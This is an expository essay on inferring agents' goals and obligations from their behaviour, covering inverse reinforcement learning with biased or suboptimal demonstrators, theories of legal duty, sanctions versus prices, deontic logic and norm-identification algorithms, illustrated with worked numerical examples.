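In simulated mazes, Jacob and colleagues' model predicted 44% of an agent's next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They had generated the agents from their own model, so the test favoured it. In human chess games, the model correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, and a rival model that adjusted a different part of the search predicted 43.8%. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which suggests that they measure something real. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that the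 players wanted to win, so the chess result is weak evidence about how well the model infers aims.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar model to infer goals from plans that fail. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches a random limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem but never reaches it, because it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer when it should have collected two other keys first. The observer's program still identified the blue gem as the goal. The program keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that do not fit the agent's next moves.

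In another maze, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. Human observers then revised their judgements about its goal, and the planning model's probabilities shifted too. A Bayesian IRL program that assumed Boltzmann rationality kept favouring the wrong gem, because it treated turning back as a random error. Over ten paths, the planning model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

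The planning model was more accurate early in the path. After a quarter of each path in the gem mazes, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for a Bayesian IRL program that had been given the recorded paths in advance to help its calculations. After three quarters of the path, the Bayesian program reached 80%, while the planning model remained at 74%. With paths from five real people, the planning model identified 79% of goals after three quarters of the path.

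### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* shows that a person who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. Suppose a woman at the canteen values cake 1, 2 or 3 units more than salad. If she never makes mistakes, she takes cake every day in all three cases. If she follows Boltzmann rationality with η = 1, she takes it at 73%, 88% or 95% of lunches, and an observer who knows η can tell the cases apart.

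Chan, Critch and Dragan measure how informative a policy is by its mutual information with the reward function,

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π),

where H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function beforehand and H(R | π) is what remains once he knows the policy. They prove that in some choices between two actions, a rational person's policy removes none of this uncertainty and a Boltzmann-rational person's removes all of it.

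They also simulated a driver joining a line of cars, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function she had, so her behaviour gave the observer only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information he needed to identify it with certainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour gave him 0.696 units. In 20 small random decision problems, seven of the eight biases they tried were more informative than rationality at some strength. They chose the best strength for each bias, so the result doesn't show that biases are typically more informative.

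An observer benefits only if he knows the agent's bias. When he wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, he could end up with worse estimates than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his prior. He often did much better when he assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or confused one form of short-sightedness with another. The people were all simulated and had one bias each, whereas real people have several at once.

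A wrong model of a bias often shows up as noise. An observer whose model omits temptation must attribute Alice's doughnut to chance, so he infers that she acts very randomly, and his predictions are vague. He should suspect his model if supposedly random errors recur in the same places or become more common as the problem gets harder. Other wrong models fit too well to be noticed. The observer cannot tell from one walk whether Beth was avoiding temptation or looking for noodles. If she takes the detour again after finding the noodle shop closed, a false belief that it was open no longer explains her route. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some wrong models fit everything a person would ever do, so further observation would not expose them.

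### Limiting the cost of errors

An observer who cannot describe an agent's errors can collect every reward function under which those errors would have been small. If the agent makes no errors, the result is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's policy optimal.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, asked what an observer could learn by watching less skilled agents as well as an optimal one. Suppose an optimal expert takes action A, while a weaker one takes action B and loses at most ξ by doing so. The optimal expert's choice implies that r(A) ≥ r(B), and the weaker expert's choice adds that r(A) − r(B) ≤ ξ, which the observer could not have learned from the optimal expert alone. Poiani and colleagues found that a weaker expert narrows the set of possible reward functions most when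 she behaves very differently from the optimal one but does almost as well. The observer may need much more data to benefit, especially if the weaker expert's behaviour is very random.

This method still needs one demonstrator who makes no errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The observer sets a number ε for each demonstrator and assumes that she earns at most ε less reward than the best policy would. Let d(s,a) be the share of her time, discounted for delay, that she spends taking action a in state s. Her average reward is then Σ r(s,a) d(s,a). To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

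A reward function fits the declaration if there are numbers V(s) such that

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + β Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a, and

(1 − β) Σ μ(s) V(s) − Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ ε,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The first line ensures that V(s) is at least the value of the best policy, and the second limits the demonstrator's loss. Both are linear in r and V, so standard software can search the set efficiently. Each demonstrator gives one such set, and the observer keeps only the reward functions that belong to all of them.

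### An example with two couriers

Suppose Ann and Ben deliver parcels for the same firm and share its aims. On each trip they take either the motorway or a back road. Let x be the reward for the motorway minus the reward for the back road, where x lies between −1 and 1.

Ann takes the motorway on 80% of trips. If the motorway is better, she loses x on the other 20%, an average of 0.2x. If the back road is better, she loses an average of 0.8 × (−x). The observer declares that she loses at most 0.1, so

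−0.125 ≤ x ≤ 0.5.

Ben takes the motorway on 40% of trips, and the observer declares that he loses at most 0.12. This gives −0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.2. Together, the two declarations leave

−0.125 ≤ x ≤ 0.2.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new ε is smaller than the new demonstrator's largest possible loss under any reward function still in the set. Before Ben is added, x could be as high as 0.5, in which case he would lose 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Any declared ε below 0.3 therefore narrows the set.

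They also give a condition that is easier to check. The set is sure to shrink if

ε < α / |Z|,

where |Z| is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new one spends on other pairs. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of her time elsewhere, ε must be below 0.004. The threshold is so low because the rewards add up to 1, which makes the average reward tiny when there are many pairs.

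### How close the set comes to the truth

Let d* describe how the truly optimal policy divides its time. Kim and colleagues define the gap as the largest loss d* has under any reward function left in the set. If the gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward function. They prove two upper bounds on the gap, both assuming that no declaration excludes the true reward function.

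One bound depends on how near the demonstrators are to optimal:

gap ≤ min ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε ),

where the minimum runs over the demonstrators and all mixtures of them, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in how they divide their time. If the motorway is really better, Ann's time differs from the optimal policy's by 0.2 on each road, so the bound is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The actual gap is 0.125, because x cannot be lower than −0.125.

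The other bound can hold even if every demonstrator is poor. Take a wrong reward function r̃, under which d* loses more than δ. Suppose there is also a reward function r′ that makes d* optimal, and a demonstrator whose loss under r′ is within δ of her limit ε. Suppose finally that d* beats her by more under r̃ than under r′. Her loss under r̃ is then the sum of three amounts:

- the loss of d* itself under r̃, which is more than δ
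- the increase in the lead of d* over her, which is positive
- her loss under r′, which is at least ε − δ

The total exceeds ε, so her declaration excludes r̃. If some demonstrator excludes every such r̃ in this way, the gap is at most δ.

Kim and colleagues say this condition needs only sufficient coverage, and prove that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. But the condition also needs some declarations to be close to the demonstrators' real losses, and an observer who does not know d* cannot check whether it holds. Ann and Ben do not meet it, because any reward function that favours the back road reduces the motorway's lead over both of them.

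### Failures of maximum entropy and rankings

Methods that fit one reward function to everyone's choices can do worse. Suppose Ann takes the motorway on 99% of trips, while three careless couriers always take the back road. The observer declares that Ann loses at most 0.01 and the others at most 1. The bound of 1 excludes nothing, but the bound on Ann implies that the back road is better by at most about 0.01, so the set of possible rewards is almost right if the motorway is better. Maximum entropy with σ = 1 instead fits the pooled choices, and gives the back road all the reward because about three quarters of those choices are for it. Kim and colleagues prove that assigning more randomness to the careless couriers would not solve this, because enough of them would still outweigh Ann.

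They also constructed a failure for methods that learn from rankings. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two almost always take a second action, and one always takes the third. A truthful ranking places each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of these three comparisons favour the second action, so the ranking method gives it all the reward. This example is a little unfair to rankings, because it leaves out the comparisons between the first demonstrator and the middle two, which would have corrected the answer. The feasible-set method was also told that the first demonstrator was optimal.

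### Tests in a grid and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent from one square to another. In one test, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table gives the optimal policy's average loss under the inferred reward function, over 20 random maps:

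| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because no demonstrator in that test was close to optimal. A low loss is not enough by itself, since a reward function that gives everything the same reward would have zero loss. Kim and colleagues avoided such functions by choosing the one under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by the widest margin.

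They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested how often the model scored a correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

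Part of this difference may come from extra information given to the feasible-set method. It used a baseline answer in which every tool was "unknown", which marked that word as bad. Maximum entropy had only the demonstrators' answers, where "unknown" was common.

### Tight bounds and flat rewards

A reward function that treats every action alike satisfies any declaration, so the feasible set is never empty, even when a declaration is too strict. Suppose x is really 0.2, so that Ben loses 0.12, but the observer declares that he loses at most 0.03. The set becomes −0.075 ≤ x ≤ 0.05, which looks more precise than before but excludes the true value. Stricter declarations shrink the set towards x = 0, where the choice of road does not matter. If the remaining reward functions barely distinguish the demonstrators from people who are clearly worse, the observer should suspect that his declarations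 are too strict.

Comparing demonstrators helps with both problems. If the observer knows that Ann does better than Ben by at least 0.05, then 0.4x ≥ 0.05, so x ≥ 0.125. With the original declarations, this leaves 0.125 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, so he can conclude that the motorway is better. With the overly strict declaration for Ben, no value of x fits, so he learns that one of his assumptions is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also suggest requiring that any action no demonstrator took be worse than the best action by some margin. This removes many flat reward functions, but it would also penalise a good shortcut that neither courier had tried.

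The hardest part is choosing ε, because its value is a claim about losses under the reward function the observer is trying to find. Kim and colleagues advise observers who do not know ε to start with loose limits and tighten them gradually, while checking performance on separate data and watching for violated constraints. Checking performance requires a measure of success that does not come from the inferred reward function.

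### When to use each approach

Limiting the size of errors works best with several demonstrators who make mistakes in different situations, and some independent evidence of how good each one is. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team with professional, test and trainee drivers. This approach helps much less when all the demonstrators make the same large mistake.

Consider the woman at the canteen who takes cake at 80% of her lunches, mostly on impulse. Suppose salad is really worth 0.65 to her and cake 0.35, so she loses 0.3 each time she takes cake, or 0.24 per lunch on average. If the observer assumes only that her average loss is at most 0.24, cake could be worth anything from 0.3 less than salad to 1 more. The true difference is within this range, but he cannot tell which dish she prefers, and watching more people with the same impulse would not help.

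Modelling the error is more useful here if the observer has independent evidence of it. If he knew how many of her cakes she took on impulse, he could leave them out and infer her preference from the other lunches. He might learn this by asking her, or by seeing what she orders when she has to choose a day ahead.

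## Whether choices reveal obligations that agents can violate

An observer who corrected for all of an agent's biases and false beliefs would know what she wants, but might still not know what she is obliged to do. For example, a driver who knowingly rolls through a stop sign to save a few seconds may not be biased or mistaken about anything. Her conduct shows that she wanted to save time, but it is poor evidence of the rule she broke.

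### Separating what is required from what is done

Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(s) is what she does in situation s. Let O(s) be the set of permissible actions in s, and assume O(s) is never empty. An action is obligatory if it is the only permissible one. The agent commits a violation in s if π(s) is not in O(s).

These definitions put no restriction on how O and π are related, so if violations are unrestricted, every set of obligations is consistent with every policy. The agent complies wherever π(s) is in O(s) and commits a violation everywhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and reward functions works in much the same way, with errors in place of violations.

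Suppose a driver regularly meets ten kinds of intersection, and at each she can stop, roll through slowly or drive on at speed. Each intersection has seven possible sets of permissible actions, because any combination of the three will do as long as it isn't empty. That makes 7¹⁰ possible traffic codes. Even if the observer knows exactly what she does at all ten intersections, the number of codes he has to consider depends on how many violations he allows:

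| Violations allowed | Codes that fit her conduct |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| At one intersection at most | 8,912,896 |
| At any number of intersections | 282,475,249 |

About a million codes remain even if he assumes that she always obeys. When he sees her stop, he can conclude that stopping is permitted but not that it is required, because she might also have been free to roll through. Preferring simple codes would not help, because the simplest code permits everything, so nobody can violate it.

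### Why knowing her desires is not enough

Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves a driver time she values at 20 cents. She correctly believes that one rolling stop in 2,000 leads to a $240 fine, which costs her 12 cents on average. She would also pay 5 cents to avoid feeling guilty. Her reasons to stop add up to 17 cents, so she rolls through.

An observer who knows that she is rational and how she values her time can conclude only that her reasons to stop are worth less than 20 cents in total. He cannot tell how much of that total comes from fear of a fine and how much from conscience. Her choice also does not show whether a rule exists, because she would roll through if there were no rule and no fine.

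If someone then tells the observer all three figures, he has everything that inverse reinforcement learning aims to find, including the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann proved he could not learn from behaviour. The fine is good evidence of a law, but he did not learn about it by watching the driver. Her guilt suggests that she thinks rolling through is wrong, but people can feel guilty about breaking a rule that no longer exists, and they can break an existing rule without feeling guilty.

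Even an agent that cares only about following norms will break some of them when they conflict. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) describe an agent that gives each norm a weight and picks the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. Suppose an autonomous ambulance gives a weight of 2 to stopping at signs and 5 to reaching a patient within eight minutes. If it can't do both, it will run the stop sign. An observer who inferred its norms from this trip would miss the rule about signs, although the ambulance took that rule into account.

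An agent's designer can distinguish its aims from its obligations because she chooses both. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the example of a home-care robot. Its reward function favours finishing tasks quickly, while separate constraints require it to serve breakfast after the shower on most days. The robot looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraints. An observer who saw it serve breakfast after the shower every day could not tell whether a constraint required that order or whether it was the fastest.

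### The bad man's view of duty

If a duty consisted only of the consequences of violating it, there would be nothing to infer beyond the agent's reasons to comply. Oliver Wendell Holmes came close to this view in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. He advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would, one "who cares only for the material consequences". To such a man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or fails to do certain things, so he sees no difference between being fined for an act and being taxed on it.

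Holmes supported this with cases in which the law requires the same payment for rightful and wrongful acts. Someone who takes property under a statute that authorises it must pay its fair value, as assessed by a jury, and so must someone who takes property wrongfully and cannot return it. Holmes could think of only two legal differences between such acts, and he considered both minor. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who pays all the damages cannot recover a share from his partners.

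Even if Holmes is right about what a duty is, an observer would learn more about the bad man's duties by watching the courts than by watching the bad man. He may misjudge what the courts will do, or break a rule because the gain is larger than the penalty.

H. L. A. Hart objected that the definition does not work for judges. A judge deciding whether to fine a driver cannot find the answer by predicting her own decision. She treats the breach of the rule as her reason for the fine. Hart also pointed out that a fine and a tax can take the same amount of money, but only the fine implies that the person paying it broke a rule meant to guide his conduct.

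Holmes said he separated law from morality only to make law easier to learn. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions. Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid penalties, is certainly an incomplete description of ordinary people. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and doubts that they are even the typical motive.

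### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, argued that economists should distinguish fines from taxes because people respond to them differently. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of his article in the magazine *Regulation*, a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, and a price is a payment for doing what is permitted. The cost of an act usually jumps when the act becomes forbidden, whereas the cost of a priced good rises gradually with the amount bought.

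Suppose a factory saves $30 by discharging its first kilogram of waste into a river, and the saving on each additional kilogram falls steadily, reaching zero at 300 kilograms. The owner wants to keep costs down and expects the authorities to detect every breach.

| Policy on discharges | Amount discharged |
|---|---|
| Price of $10 per kilogram | 200 kg |
| Price of $11 per kilogram | 190 kg |
| Limit of 100 kg, with a $5,000 fine | 100 kg |
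| Limit of 100 kg, with a $6,000 fine | 100 kg |
| Limit of 110 kg, with a $5,000 fine | 110 kg |

Exceeding the 100-kilogram limit would save the owner at most $2,000, so the owner would obey with either fine. Most people are far from the point where breaking the rule would benefit them, so moderate changes in a sanction have little effect on what they do, but moving the limit does change it. A small change in a price affects behaviour because many people are nearly indifferent about buying a little more.

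If many factories discharge exactly 100 kilograms and raising the fine doesn't change this, a sanction is a plausible explanation. But an airline that charges extra for bags over 23 kilograms will also see many bags just below the limit, and a passenger who pays the charge has done nothing wrong. A weak sanction may leave no such pattern. If the fine were $1,500, the owner would pay it and discharge all 300 kilograms, as he would with no limit.

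Cooter also suggests looking at how officials set the payment. A price usually depends on the harm done, not the person's state of mind. A sanction is usually heavier for deliberate offences and need not vary with the harm. How the payment is set is often better evidence than the factory's conduct, but the observer has to get this information from courts and regulators.

### Fines for late parents

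A fine can also change what people believe about a rule. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if parents came late. The parents' contract mentioned no penalty. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. They removed it at the start of the seventeenth week without explanation.

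The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was:

| Centres | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

If the fine had only added 10 shekels to the cost of being late, it should have reduced late arrivals. An observer would have to conclude either that parents liked paying fines or that something else about their situation had changed.

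Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine that the owner would not respond to repeated delays with something severe, such as expelling the child. In their model, half the owners can take severe action and the other half can only impose a fine, so an owner who announces a fine reveals that she is mild. Suppose a parent thinks each late arrival carries a 1% risk of expulsion if the owner is severe, and that an expulsion would cost him 3,000 shekels. At first he expects a delay to cost 0.5 × 0.01 × 3,000 = 15 shekels. After the announcement he expects it to cost only the 10-shekel fine. If another half-hour at work is worth 12 shekels to him, he will start coming late.

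Another explanation is that the fine turned late pick-up into a service that parents could buy. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about the cost of half an hour's babysitting. In a later study of the question, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe the original finding this way and say that the fine displaced parents' social reasons for being punctual.

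Under the first of these explanations, parents were still obliged to be on time, but broke the rule more often once they knew the penalty was mild. Under the second, they were no longer obliged to be on time if they paid. Both can explain why lateness increased and did not fall after the fine ended. The gradual rise over three or four weeks also fits the first explanation, in which parents were testing how the centres would react, but a new custom could also take a few weeks to spread.

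The experiment is good evidence that a small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, but not that fines usually do. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that fines usually have this effect, and they note that a very large fine would presumably have kept everyone punctual.

### Habits and accepted rules

Hart's distinction between a habit and a rule suggests that other evidence, about how people react to departures from the usual behaviour, might have settled the question. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that a group can have a habit if its members merely behave alike. To have a rule, at least some of them must also treat the behaviour as a standard, which means they criticise people who depart from it and think the departure justifies the criticism.

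Suppose most people in an office buy coffee at eleven and wash their own cups. Nobody minds if a colleague skips the coffee, so buying it is a habit. If she leaves a dirty cup in the sink, someone complains and she apologises or makes an excuse, which suggests that washing it is an obligation. An observer who counted only coffees and clean cups might find both rates at 90% and miss this difference. The relevant evidence at the day-care centres would be whether late parents still apologised after the fine began, and whether teachers still thought those parents had done something wrong.

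Hart illustrated the problem with an observer who records only regularities in traffic. The observer may notice that cars usually stop when a light turns red, and treat the red light as a sign that they will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. He would miss that many drivers treat the light as a reason to stop, and would criticise someone who didn't.

Not everyone in the group needs to accept the rule. Some may obey only from fear, like the bad man, and others may not obey at all. But Hart thought a group's social rules are reflected in what most of its members do, so a custom that most people ignored and nobody defended would hardly count as a social rule. A statute, by contrast, can remain law even if most people ignore it, because officials accept the general tests for what counts as law in their system.

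### Why "obligatory" does not imply "done"

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a precise way to state the mistake of reading obligations off conduct. In standard deontic logic, which Engesser and Ciabattoni identify with a system called KD, Op means that p is obligatory. One of its axioms is

Op → ¬O¬p,

which means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The system does not contain

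Op → p,

which would mean that people do whatever is obligatory. On the usual interpretation, Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, and the actual world need not be one of them.

Suppose an observer sees that a driver did not stop (¬p) and concludes that she had no duty to stop (¬Op). This inference is equivalent to assuming Op → p, which makes a violation (Op ∧ ¬p) a contradiction. If the observer also infers that whatever people do is obligatory, he adds p → Op, and "obligatory" then means the same as "done".

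The axiom also empties duties that arise only after a breach. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, give the example of a plaza where littering is forbidden. Someone who drops litter must pick it up, and she has to pay a fine if she doesn't do so in time. Let p be "she drops no litter" and q be "she picks it up". The duty to repair the breach is then

(Op ∧ ¬p) → Oq.

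If Op → p is an axiom, the condition in brackets is never true. The formula then holds whatever q stands for, even "she drops some more". If an observer who accepts the axiom sees a woman drop a wrapper, go back for it and apologise, he cannot describe her as making up for a breach. Mellema and Dignum avoid the problem by recording violations explicitly. They also record when each one happened, so they can represent a person who breaks the same norm several times and repairs some of the breaches.

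Some more sophisticated logics have a similar difficulty. They let new information cancel an obligation, which is useful for rules with exceptions, but in some of them a breach also cancels the obligation. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, mentions the example of a cottage that must not have a fence. Once somebody builds a fence, these logics no longer imply that there should be no fence, so they have no obvious way to represent the violation.

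An observer therefore has to distinguish breaches from exceptions. Etiquette may forbid eating with your fingers but require it for asparagus. A diner who picks up an asparagus spear has not broken the general rule, because the special rule overrides it. By contrast, if one rule forbids killing and a second requires anyone who does kill to do it gently, a gentle murderer obeys the second rule but still breaks the first.

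Parent separates these cases with three conditions. A special rule overrides a general one only if the two rules require incompatible things, the special rule applies in a narrower set of circumstances, and someone in those circumstances could still obey the general rule. A diner eating asparagus could use a fork, so the special rule can override the general one. Nobody can kill someone while obeying the rule against killing, so the requirement to kill gently doesn't override that rule. An observer needs a list of rules before he can apply these conditions, and they don't help him infer that list from people's behaviour.

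### Caps on violations and costly compliance

To learn about obligations from conduct, an observer has to make assumptions about how violations happen. The simplest is a cap, such as assuming that people break a rule at most 10% of the time. The observer can then reject any proposed rule that people break more often, but still cannot tell a rule from a habit. If 95% of people in an office have coffee at eleven, the cap allows both a rule requiring coffee and a rule permitting people to drink whatever they like. The observer also cannot check whether the cap is correct without already knowing the rules.

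An observer can learn more if he already knows people's goals and sees them comply even when it works against those goals. Suppose each driver values the time lost by stopping at 20 cents. When no other car is near, 50% of drivers stop at intersections with a stop sign, and 10% stop at similar intersections without a sign. If the drivers are otherwise alike, the sign apparently gave about 40% of them an extra reason to stop that was strong enough to change their choice.

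That reason could be respect for the law or fear of a fine, so he might repeat the comparison where drivers know that the police never patrol. If the difference is still 35 percentage points, fear of a fine cannot explain much of it. He would then have good evidence that many drivers think they should stop, although they might be wrong about the law.

Compliance is usually more informative than violation in comparisons like this. A driver who gives up something she is known to want must have some reason, whereas one who takes what she wants may have no duty to refrain or may be ignoring one. The method also depends on knowing her goals from another source, because an observer who infers them from the same drives could conclude that she stops because she likes stopping.

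### Choices between menus

People sometimes choose which options they will have later, and this can reveal a conflict that their final choice does not. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) study someone who first chooses a menu and then an option from it. If she cared only about getting the best option, adding another to the menu could never make her worse off. When she prefers the smaller menu, Gul and Pesendorfer infer that the extra option would tempt her.

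In their model, u(x) is the value she gives to option x when she commits to it in advance, and v(x) is how tempting it is. A menu M is worth

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options in M. She picks the option with the highest u + v, and pays a cost if it is less tempting than the most tempting option on the menu.

Suppose that for a woman at a canteen, salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2 and v = 2:

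| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Cake only | Cake | 4 − 2 = 2 |

An observer who saw her only at the counter would see her take salad whenever it was available, with no sign that she wanted cake. Her preference for a canteen without cake shows that cake tempts her and that resisting it is unpleasant. If cake had v = 4, she would give in and eat it, but her choice of menu would still show that she would rather commit to salad.

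Her commitment ranking may come from concern for her health rather than from any obligation. In *Ashamed to be selfish*, Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012) use menus to study a person's norms more directly. In their model, a woman divides money between herself and someone else, who sees the division she chooses but not how she chose the menu. She feels shame if she does not pick the division she considers normatively best.

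Suppose a person chooses between two menus of ways to divide money with someone else. The first contains only one division, $10 for her and $1 for the other person. The second also offers $6 each. She cares only about her own money, except that she would pay $3 to avoid the shame of rejecting the equal split. From the second menu she would still take the $10, but the shame would make it worth only $7 to her. She therefore prefers the first menu. This preference reveals that she accepts a norm in favour of the equal split, even though she would not follow it. Dillenberger and Sadowski show that, in their model, a person's choices identify her private ranking, her norm and her shame.

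The inference depends on the model, because Gul and Pesendorfer's could explain the same choice differently. She might think she should keep the $10, perhaps to pay off a debt, and avoid the second menu because generosity tempts her. To distinguish the two explanations, an observer could let her choose the division in secret too. She should then stop avoiding the second menu if her shame comes from being watched, but still avoid it if generosity tempts her.

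Even if the shame explanation is right, her choices reveal only the norm she accepts. Other people may not share it, and someone who has never felt ashamed of being selfish could have the same obligation without avoiding the larger menu.

### Rebukes at a stop sign

Other people's reactions can provide evidence of a norm even when most people break it. Suppose an observer who does not know what a stop sign means wants to find out whether a norm forbids rolling through it. He watches 100 drivers at the sign and sees 40 stop and 60 roll through. On similar roads without a sign, 40% of drivers also stop, because of cross traffic or ordinary caution.

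He should expect about 40% of drivers to stop whether there is no such norm or there is one that they ignore. The record is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it should not change his opinion, and watching a million more drivers would not help.

Capping violations at 10% would make matters worse. He would then expect at least 90% of drivers to stop if the norm existed. Compared with the hypothesis that there is no norm, the probability of his record would be at most

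(0.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰) / (0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻³³

times as large. If the norm does exist, he will have rejected it with near certainty because he was wrong about how well people obey.

Now suppose he also records what happens afterwards, and sees bystanders or other drivers rebuke 5 of the 60 who rolled through. From experience elsewhere, he expects people to rebuke 8% of those who roll through if a norm forbids it, and 1% if none does. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the rebukes favour the norm, is

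(0.08 / 0.01)⁵ × (0.92 / 0.99)⁵⁵ ≈ 32,768 × 0.0177 ≈ 580.

The first factor comes from the five rebukes and the second from the 55 drivers who escaped one. If he started with odds of 1 to 10 that the norm existed, he should now put them at about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Fewer rebukes would have led to a different conclusion:

| Rebukes among 60 drivers | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the norm exists |
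|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | About 1 to 800 |
| 2 | 0.91 | About 1 to 11 |
| 3 | 7.8 | About 1 to 1.3 |
| 5 | 580 | About 58 to 1 |

The calculation depends heavily on the two rebuke rates. If people in this town complain about harmless driving more than he thought, so that the rate without a norm is 5%, the five rebukes have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and his odds are about 1 to 6. The calculation also treats the rebukes as independent. If one irritable resident delivered all five, they are much weaker evidence of a town norm. The observer should also watch how people react to drivers who stop. If drivers behind them honk, local custom may favour rolling through.

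Algorithms for learning norms can use reactions in the same way, but they need some account of when people react, because many people say nothing when they see a violation and some complain about things that no norm forbids.

Even if the rebuke were perfectly reliable, the observer would not know what kind of standard the driver had broken. The person who shouted might have been citing the vehicle code, defending a local custom, or expressing a personal view about safety. The observer can read the code to find out whether the law requires drivers to stop. If the law is unwritten, he would need evidence that people accept the practice as legally required, an acceptance that international lawyers call *opinio juris*.

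Rebukes also cannot show that a rule is just. In the segregated American South, white passengers rebuked Black passengers who sat at the front of a bus. The rebukes were strong evidence that a rule existed, and many of the white passengers thought it was right, but the rule was unjust.

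## Learning norms from compliance, violation and punishment

An observer who wants to learn a group's norms can watch what its members do, what they avoid and whom they punish. Computer scientists call this task norm identification and have written algorithms that use each kind of evidence, mostly for software agents that join a system without knowing its rules. Every algorithm makes an assumption about how often agents break norms, and most do badly when it is wrong.

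### Routes that everyone avoids

The simplest assumption is that nobody ever breaks a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which they first presented in 2013, start from there. Suppose a newcomer watches people travel from Aberdeen to Paris and does not know that a norm forbids passing through London. He does know every plan that would achieve each goal. For each trip he takes three steps:

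1. He works out the traveller's goal from her actions.
2. He notes everything she did on the way. Any of it might be obligatory, and none of it can be forbidden.
3. He generates all the other plans that would have taken her from the same start to the same goal. Anything in those plans that she did not do might be forbidden.

After many trips, the possible obligations are the things every traveller did, and the possible prohibitions are the things some plan included but no traveller did. The newcomer treats passing through London as possibly prohibited until a single traveller does it, and then drops the prohibition for good.

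Oren and Meneguzzi therefore added a version that counts the observations for and against each norm. It keeps a prohibition if the ratio of avoidances to breaches exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the prohibition on London stays if 17 travellers avoid it and 3 do not, since 17/3 is about 5.7. But if there were ten equally good routes and no norms, people would avoid each route about nine times for every time they used it, so all ten would look forbidden. The published pseudocode also never increases the count against an obligation, presumably by mistake.

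In a simulated road network where every driver obeyed the norms, an early version of the method found them, but after only a few trips it also listed many obligations that did not exist. A more basic problem is that the method does not account for whether the avoided route was worth taking. Drivers may avoid a road because it is slow, and Oren and Meneguzzi accept that such differences between routes lead to false prohibitions.

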